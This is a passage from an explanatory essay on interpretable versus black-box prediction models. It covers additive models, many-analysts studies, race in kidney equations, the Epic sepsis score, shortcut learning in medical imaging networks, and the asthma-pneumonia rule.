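Civil wars and teenagers' lives are unusually hard to predict, but additive models also do well on more ordinary tables of data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that they remain competitive with neural networks on such data, although networks do better on more complex kinds. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods.

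They also tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data, which was Cox's concern. For each of 40 datasets, they used an algorithm to find a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard to predict, then trained on the rest and tested on that region. The additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, probably because smooth curves give more sensible values in a gap than the abrupt steps of a tree. This covers only part of Cox's concern, because the relationship between features and outcome stayed the same. The experiment didn't test what happens when that relationship changes, as it would if a recession made late payments more or less serious.

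These results are a weaker argument for oversight because the model that ranked so well contained a term for every pair of features. A table with 30 features would produce 30 curves and 435 heat maps. A person could in principle inspect them all, but they are far more than would fit on Rudin's index card.

Additive models also have a new competitor in TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given a table of past cases and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. In benchmark results from *xRFM* (2025), its second version was close to the best boosted trees, with a chess-style rating of 1419 against 1441 for CatBoost. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives TabPFN an average score of 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The most relevant results here come from *Tabular Foundation Models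 for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), in which TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets at predicting who would default, and on six of seven at predicting how much the lender would lose.

These results count against Rudin's claim that complex networks can't make progress on noisy problems, since loan default is about as noisy as the problems she has in mind. They don't settle how much a lender gives up by using an additive model, because CatBoost is not one. If additive models roughly match boosted trees, they probably perform worse than TabPFN-3 too. A direct comparison on credit data would measure the gap.

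A bank that switched to TabPFN would keep some of the five controls. The inputs would still be named columns, so the bank could define them, delete one, or correct an entry and rerun the prediction. But a loan officer would have no curve to read, and the bank would have no simple way to guarantee that another late payment never improves a score.

### Where the argument stops

People can misread an additive model even when it is as accurate as its rivals. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for fitting additive models and found that they could be equally accurate and still produce different or even contradictory curves, so the Rashomon effect applies within this family of models too. The paper also found that models restricted to very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, so the model with the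 fewest features isn't always the best.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends on many features in combination. For example, three fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is "yes" if the number of heads is odd. Knowing the result of one or two coins leaves the chance of a yes at 50%, so even an additive model with every pair term can do no better than guess. A decision tree that checks all three coins is always right, and it has only eight endpoints. People who set the structure therefore need to know roughly what kind of pattern to expect. With a few features, they can try several forms and compare them.

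The additive form is useless for photographs, even as a starting point. The brightness of one pixel is almost irrelevant to whether a picture shows a chair, and the same chair covers different pixels if the camera moves. No one, including a radiologist, could interpret a curve for pixel 4,017. The structure restores control only if its inputs are things people can name, so for images, researchers have tried training networks to detect named concepts first and then base the prediction on those.

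## What has gone wrong when people chose the variables

Scorecards and additive models depend on people choosing sensible inputs. But specialists working from the same data often disagree about which to include, and some of their choices have harmed patients for years.

### One dataset, many teams

Breiman showed that many models can fit the same data about equally well, but he found most of them by computer, so experts might still settle on the same one. To test this, several research groups have given many teams the same dataset and question.

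Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered players in English, French, German and Spanish leagues and listed the number of games and cards for each pair of player and referee. Two people had rated each player's skin tone on a scale from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark). The teams chose which other variables to include, such as a player's position, height or club.

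The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Between them, the teams used 21 different combinations of variables. Apart from the number of games, which every team used, only the player's position appeared in more than half of the analyses.

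The range exaggerates the disagreement. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 24 of the 29 estimates were between 1.02 and 1.48. The team that reported 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so its estimate was very imprecise. The estimates also differed for reasons other than the choice of variables. Three teams added no other variables and got 1.38, 1.39 and 1.71. Logistic models tended to give larger effects than linear ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

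One choice of variables did seem to matter. When the teams compared their work, one team leader noticed that some teams may have missed the effect because they had controlled for league and club. The data gave each player's club when the records were compiled, not when he received each red card, so a player who had changed clubs had all his earlier cards listed under his new one. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them. Controlling for league and club sounds sensible, and knowing about football would not have been enough to spot the problem without checking how the club column had been filled in.

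Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, mainly blamed the question, which teams understood in different ways. For example, it could be about dark-skinned players overall, or compared with others in the same position. If dark-skinned players were more often defenders, and defenders foul more, the two questions would have different answers and need different variables. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study with many analysts, cites work that found, contrary to Silberzahn and colleagues, that results were more similar the more confidence other analysts had in a team's method.

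### How much the choice of variables explained

In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace the disagreement to particular decisions. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using an international survey of attitudes and figures on immigration for 31 countries. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 models. About 58% of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

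Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision behind each model, including which variables to use, how to measure them, which countries to include and what kind of model to fit. They tried to predict the results from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. The design decisions together explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the analysts' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%.

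Everyone had been given the same survey, so the differences between models must have come from what the analysts did with it. The low figure means that the researchers could not attribute those differences to individual decisions, not that the decisions hardly mattered. A likely reason is that the effect of one decision depends on the others, just as the apparent effect of a flu vaccine depends on whether the model includes age. The 107 decisions form more than 5,000 possible pairs, and 71 teams are far too few to estimate the effects of so many.

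The teams' estimates also varied less than the split between positive and negative results suggests. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, so even a tiny effect could be statistically significant. On this reading, most teams found that immigration made almost no difference, but some of them reported that tiny difference as a positive or negative effect. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, added that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since the survey asked about six policies.

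The disagreement was harder to dismiss in ecology. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) had 174 teams each analyse one of two datasets. The first came from an experiment that moved blue tit chicks between nests, and teams used it to estimate how much competition with siblings affects a chick's growth. Converted to correlations, their answers ranged from about −0.91 to 0.36, with an average of −0.34. Of 131 estimates, 118 were negative, so most analysts at least agreed on the direction. The second dataset was used to estimate how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, and of 79 estimates, 15 were significantly negative and 11 significantly positive.

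In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould and colleagues also measured how unusual each model's set of variables was. This measure explained only 0.6% of the variation in the estimates' distance from the average for the blue tits and 0.02% for the eucalyptus. It is a crude test of whether odd choices of variables lead to odd results, because it ignores *which* variables made a set unusual. For the eucalyptus, the choice of data mattered more. The most extreme results came from analysts who had averaged heavily or used a small part of the data, in one case 18 of 351 plots.

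The blue tit data also show how a sensible-looking variable can cause trouble. The highest and lowest estimates came from the same analyst, who used the same explanatory variables to predict chicks' weight and leg length. Two of those variables were counts of the chicks in the nest, one made just after the researchers had moved some of them and the other on day 14. The counts had a correlation of 0.89, so the model could give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative coefficient, and the two would nearly cancel out. The first count's coefficient was positive for weight and negative for leg length, which, read alone, would have suggested that having more siblings makes a chick heavier but shortens its legs.

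These datasets may have been unusually open to interpretation, but *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered a sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study. According to the abstract, only 34% of the new analyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

The *read* control, here meaning learning about the world from a model's weights, failed in these studies. More testing on held-out cases would not have solved this, because a model can predict well while getting the effect of immigration or grass cover wrong, and nobody knew the true effect. A clearer question would probably have helped more.

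### How a deleted variable comes back

A bank can lose the power to *exclude* a variable even when its experts agree on what to leave out. Suppose a risk score should be

*y* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂,

and the law forbids the bank to use *x*₂. Suppose also that *x*₂ is on average half of *x*₁, so that *x*₂ = 0.5*x*₁ + *u*, where *u* averages zero whatever the value of *x*₁. Then

*y* = *x*₁ + 2(0.5*x*₁ + *u*) = 2*x*₁ + 2*u*.

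A regression on *x*₁ alone treats 2*u* as noise and gives *x*₁ a weight of 2 instead of 1. The extra 1 comes from the part of *x*₂ that *x*₁ can predict. In general, if the weights are *b*₁ and *b*₂ and *x*₂ is on average *d* times *x*₁, deleting *x*₂ changes the weight of *x*₁ from *b*₁ to *b*₁ + *b*₂*d*.

In a hypothetical example, *x*₁ is 1 for applicants who live in Northside and 0 for those in Southside, and *x*₂ is 1 for members of a legally protected group and 0 for everyone else. Half of Northside's applicants belong to the group, and none of Southside's do.

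| Applicants | Number | Score with both variables | Score after deleting *x*₂ | Score if *x*₁ kept its weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, in the group | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Northside, not in the group | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Southside, not in the group | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gap between group and others | | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Deleting *x*₂ halves the gap between the group and everyone else. But half of the remaining gap exists only because the neighbourhood has become a proxy for the group. The other people in Northside are worse off than before, because the model now adds a point to their risk based on who their neighbours are.

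The bank could delete the neighbourhood as well, but a real scorecard may have dozens of characteristics that each carry a little of the same information. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed an alternative in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The bank would fit the model with *x*₂ included, which keeps the weight of *x*₁ at 1, and then score every applicant as if they had the same value of *x*₂. This loses some accuracy because it ignores part of what the neighbourhood predicts. It also requires the bank to know who belongs to the group, and US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except for mortgages.

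The usual tests make this problem worse, because the model with the inflated weight predicts better than the one without it. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the gap, and that also requires data on the forbidden variable. (The health-cost model had no race variable either, though there the main fault was in the label.)

### Race in the kidney equations

For more than two decades, many US laboratories reported better kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same test results, because of one number in an equation that specialists had designed.

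Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level can mean that the kidneys are failing or that the patient has a lot of muscle.

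In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation for estimating GFR from creatinine, based on 1,628 people in a trial of diets for kidney disease. Black participants had a higher directly measured GFR than others of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.18 for Black patients. Levey and colleagues suggested that the difference was due to greater average muscle mass. About one participant in eight was Black, and the trial's staff had recorded race without explicit criteria. Levey and colleagues tested the equation on participants they had set aside, so it passed the kind of test that Breiman recommended.

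A replacement in 2009 drew on a much larger sample and reduced the multiplier to 1.159. For a man with a creatinine level *c* above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the new estimate was

GFR = 141 × (*c* / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black).

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation estimates a kidney filtration rate (GFR) of 17.9 if he is White and 20.8 if he is Black. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower. The White man could start immediately, while the Black man would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

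Salman Ahmed and colleagues studied the effect on 2,225 Black patients in a Boston hospital network, in a paper first published in 2020. Without the multiplier, 743 of them, or a third, would have moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease. For 64 patients, the estimate would have fallen from above 20 to 20 or below, and doctors had not referred any of them for a transplant.

Critics objected that race is a poor stand-in for muscle mass. It is a social category that hospitals record inconsistently, and the equation did not specify whether to apply the multiplier to a patient with one Black and one White parent. Medical students led some of the campaigns, and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, dropped the multiplier in 2017. In 2020 the two main US kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended a new equation without race in September 2021. The US transplant network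 later barred hospitals from using the old multiplier and told them to correct the waiting times of Black patients whose listing it had delayed. By March 2024 hospitals had done this for more than 14,000 people, who were credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported.

Removing the term also removed useful information. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, tested several versions against measured GFR. The table shows the typical error, with positive numbers for estimates that were too high.

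| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the multiplier would have made the estimates for Black patients less accurate. Refitting the equation halved that error but made the estimates for everyone else too high. Errors in either direction can do harm, since a GFR estimate that is too low may lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or give too small a dose. A better solution is to measure something that depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both creatinine and a blood protein called cystatin C were more accurate than the new equation based on creatinine alone.

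The main failure was in defining the variable. Specialists chose race, accepted a vague way of recording it and offered an explanation that they had not tested by measuring muscle. They checked the equation's accuracy, but nobody checked early on how the multiplier would affect patients near the treatment cutoffs. This counts against the idea that a domain expert's approval makes a feature safe.

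The same case also supports the first view. The multiplier was published, and many laboratory reports gave two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. A medical student with a calculator could work out its effect on a particular patient. After the profession decided to remove it, hospitals could use old creatinine results to recalculate when each patient would have qualified. *Read*, *exclude* and *correct* all worked, but it took 22 years and repeated objections from people outside the group that designed the equation.

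### A sepsis score that outsiders could not inspect

People can choose every variable in a model and still leave its users with little control. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a score that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. The model, which hundreds of hospitals used, was a form of logistic regression that added up weighted variables much as a scorecard does. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and drug orders, and Epic had developed it from about 405,000 patient records in three health systems. But Epic didn't publish the formula, and outside researchers had little information about how well it worked.

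Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of the stays that did.

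Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the score before using it. A different alert level would have caught more cases and raised more false alarms, but it could not have improved the 0.63, because that figure measures how well the score ranks patients across all alert levels. Elsewhere, Patrick Lyons and colleagues found values from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, while a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina reported much more favourable results, with the score catching 86% of cases.

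The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, which helps explain why the score could look better than it was. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be much use. The model that predicted high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs had the same fault. Fahad Kamran and colleagues later tested the score at Michigan using only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on suspected sepsis, and it did about as well as chance.

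Any doctor who had seen "antibiotic order" and its weight on a list of inputs could have raised this objection. But Epic did not disclose the weights, so hospitals could not fully see how the score was calculated, and they had no simple way to exclude antibiotic orders and refit the model. Epic had also chosen a definition of sepsis that relied partly on billing records. In 2022 Epic released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a different definition of sepsis, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

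Both the choice of variables and the lack of testing were to blame. Epic chose an input that revealed what doctors already suspected, and hospitals adopted the score before anyone independent had published a large test of it. Wong and colleagues discovered that the score worked badly from its output and the patients' records, without needing the formula. The kidney equation, by contrast, was open for anyone to read and passed its accuracy tests, but for years few people asked how it affected the patients it scored.

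## What has gone wrong when training found the features

Antibiotic orders were a bad input for Epic's sepsis score, but somebody could object to them because the input had a name. Deep networks can rely on equally bad features that nobody has named. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the settings where people use the model.

Networks learn shortcuts because training adjusts their weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, using any pattern that reduces them. Suppose most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set come from one hospital, where technicians put a distinctive metal marker in the corner of each image. Detecting the marker then reduces errors, as detecting a cloudy patch in the lung does, and may be easier. The test set is usually a random sample of the same collection, so the marker predicts pneumonia there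 too and the shortcut raises the test score.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a group of Indiana hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

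The 0.931 was misleading even for the two familiar hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. In roughly three-quarters of such pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network that recognised the hospital could rank them correctly without detecting pneumonia. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

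The researchers trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. It often picked up the metal markers, but they weren't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% in every group.

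| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The figures in the last column are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is clear in every row except the balanced one, where it almost disappears.

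Building a model for just one hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's scanners stored images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the images.

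### COVID-19 models that looked outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The training data typically combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. Their version took 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. A network could get a perfect score on such data just by telling the two sources apart.

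The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To check these clues, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Random patches of the same size almost never had such large effects.

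Testing in another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray in new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that partly detects sex will score better in both, although sex isn't a sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore thought that even the performance the networks kept in Spain was partly due to shortcuts.

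These models probably did little direct harm. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave considered their clinical use "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason. Better data helped. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that check whether an irrelevant property such as sharpness or contrast separates positive images from negative ones. These networks found such differences in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

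### Equal scores, different behaviour

In Zech's pooled data, recognising the hospital improved the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which a model that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't get equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect again, but they asked what happens to those models when conditions change.

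Researchers trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's standard score did not usefully predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. A larger network trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its accuracy there still varied about eight times as much as on the standard test.

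The same thing happened with medical models. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records relied to varying degrees on when staff had ordered blood tests, which depends partly on hospital routine. These were laboratory tests of changed conditions, not failures in clinics, but eye clinics do commonly get new cameras.

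If a model doesn't need a shortcut to score well, removing the shortcut shouldn't lower its score. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and the model predicted equally well. They could do this because the time was a named column. An image network has no column for "looks like a photograph from camera 5", so nobody can remove that shortcut in the same way.

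Named quantities don't prevent underspecification, but they can make it easier to fix. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* that the person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at a rate of about

*β* − 1/*D*,

so the data reveal only this difference. Suppose it is 0.3 a day. That fits *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 5, in which case about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak. It fits *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10 equally well, and then the peak is about 40%. The early case counts can't settle which is right, but a doctor who has measured how long patients stay infectious can. Cox wanted parameters with subject-matter meanings for much the same reason.

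Knowledge of the subject isn't always enough, though. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so each model used a different selection. All the models did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied widely on people from other backgrounds, and their British results barely predicted which would do best there. Although every feature had a name, a geneticist would still have had to test the models on the second group to find out.

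### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from several hospitals. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

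The researchers looked for a simple explanation but didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, diagnoses and body build gave 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made almost no difference.

Damaging the images didn't remove the information either. Networks still scored 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Networks scored 0.90 or 0.91 with any one square blacked out, and 0.87 with only the top left square. Another filter left only fine texture, and networks could still recognise race when the radiologists on the team were no longer sure the picture was an X-ray.

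This rules out the simplest of the five controls, deleting the variable. A bank can delete a column for race, but an X-ray has no such column, and blurring the image until the networks can no longer predict race would also make it useless for diagnosis. Leaving groups out of the training data may not help either. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, networks trained only to measure breast density contained enough information to predict race with scores of about 0.8, whether or not their training images had included racial variation.

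A network that contains information about race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its features. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients, which shows that the information was available but not whether the original network used it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks and compared many of them in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Networks whose features revealed more about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For race and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. This makes it more likely that the networks used race, but doesn't prove it.

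Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the information during training. One method penalises a network when a second network can work out a patient's group from its features. On new images from the same source, such methods could nearly close a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in how often the network missed an enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, networks that were fairer on images from the original source tended to be less fair on outside images. Networks that encoded less about patients' groups were often the fairest on outside images. Developers therefore have a weak substitute for deleting a column, and have to check it again in each new hospital.

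It's also unclear where the racial information comes from. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks given ultrasound videos of the heart could predict age and sex at a new institution, but their predictions of race transferred poorly and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, even though these are named columns that a doctor reads every day.

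### Shortcuts in newer models

Larger models and broader training haven't eliminated shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that edits a chest X-ray to add a chosen disease, and uses it to test networks that look for many diseases at once. These include *foundation models*, which are trained on large collections and then adapted to many tasks. Many of these networks used signs of one disease as evidence for another. Adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

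Language models also rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested whether such models could extract facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. When a note mentioned drinking, one version of Meta's Llama wrongly inferred drug use 66% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 34%. Warning it not to assume drug use without evidence is an unusually accessible control, because a nurse could write the warning, but it still left the error rate at 41%.

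Other shortcuts are harder to guess. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate sentence structures with subjects, so a model may do worse on a question whose grammar is typical of a different subject. The tests did not include models trained to reason before answering, so this may not apply to the newest ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 patterns that mislead models answering questions about pictures, and found that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but made the models worse overall.

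Researchers have begun to automate the search. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads the training texts and suggests patterns that might act as shortcuts. It describes each pattern in plain English and writes a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the pattern changes the classifier's output. This provides a name for a learned feature and a way to measure it after training, but only if a person or a model has first suggested that feature.

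Methods that search a network's features directly can give different results. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from April 2026, compares several such methods on chest X-ray models. *Linear probes*, which look for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that predicts an attribute, found patients' sex in most of the models but missed race in all of them. Two other kinds of test flagged both attributes. A hospital that ran only the probes might wrongly conclude that its model contained no information about race.

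### What a list of features would have shown

Anyone who could read the features would have noticed some of these failures. A test in another hospital would have revealed others that even a careful reader would have missed. Shortcuts that work in every hospital require a third kind of evidence. For instance, Zech and colleagues warn that a network for detecting a collapsed lung may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass a test in another hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

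| Problem | Visible in a list of named features? | Revealed by testing elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network recognises the hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Collapsed-lung network detects chest tubes | Yes | Probably not, unless the test uses untreated patients |
| COVID-19 network detects the patient's sex | Yes | Not if the disease differs between the sexes there too |
| Eye networks differ on a new camera | No | Yes, with images from that camera |
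| Genetic models differ outside the British group | No | Yes, with people from other groups |
| Disease network uses race | Only if race is itself a feature | Only if someone compares errors between groups |

The first three rows are the best evidence that people lost some oversight when training took over the choice of features. A doctor would be very unlikely to approve "which hospital took the picture" as a sign of pneumonia. But for photographs and X-rays, there was never a short list of sensible medical features that worked equally well. The kidney equations and the sepsis score also show that people sometimes approve bad features, or never get to see them.

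### Signals that experts had missed

Training can also find features that experts didn't know to look for. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The networks distinguished men from women with a score of 0.97 and estimated a person's age to within about three years on average. Eye doctors had not known that a retinal photograph showed a person's sex, so they could not have listed that feature in advance.

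Black patients with knee arthritis in the United States report more pain than other patients whose X-rays doctors have graded as equally severe, which could suggest that the extra pain has causes outside the knee. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays, instead of the doctors' grade. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have a physical cause that X-rays show but the grading system misses.

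Networks can recognise race from X-rays, so this one might simply have predicted more pain for Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues mention a knee X-ray model for arthritis that could not identify patients' race, which is some evidence against this. But Pierson's team could not say exactly what their network had detected in the knee, so a surgeon can't look for it in the next patient or notice when the network gets it wrong.

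## Do experts who can see the features catch the errors?

Features need names so that people can check them, but someone still has to read the model and notice what is wrong. They might find a fault in the whole model, notice that it is wrong about a particular case, or work out what to change. Studies of people reading models often mix these tasks, although someone can be good at one and bad at another.

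### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks made the best predictions. On a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another. The team rejected the neural networks for a clinical trial, even though these results made them the obvious choice.

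The reason was a rule found by a less accurate program, which learned readable rules from the patients' records. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the pattern to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

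The team assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and it knew several ways to fix that, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without those patients. But the researchers were worried because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

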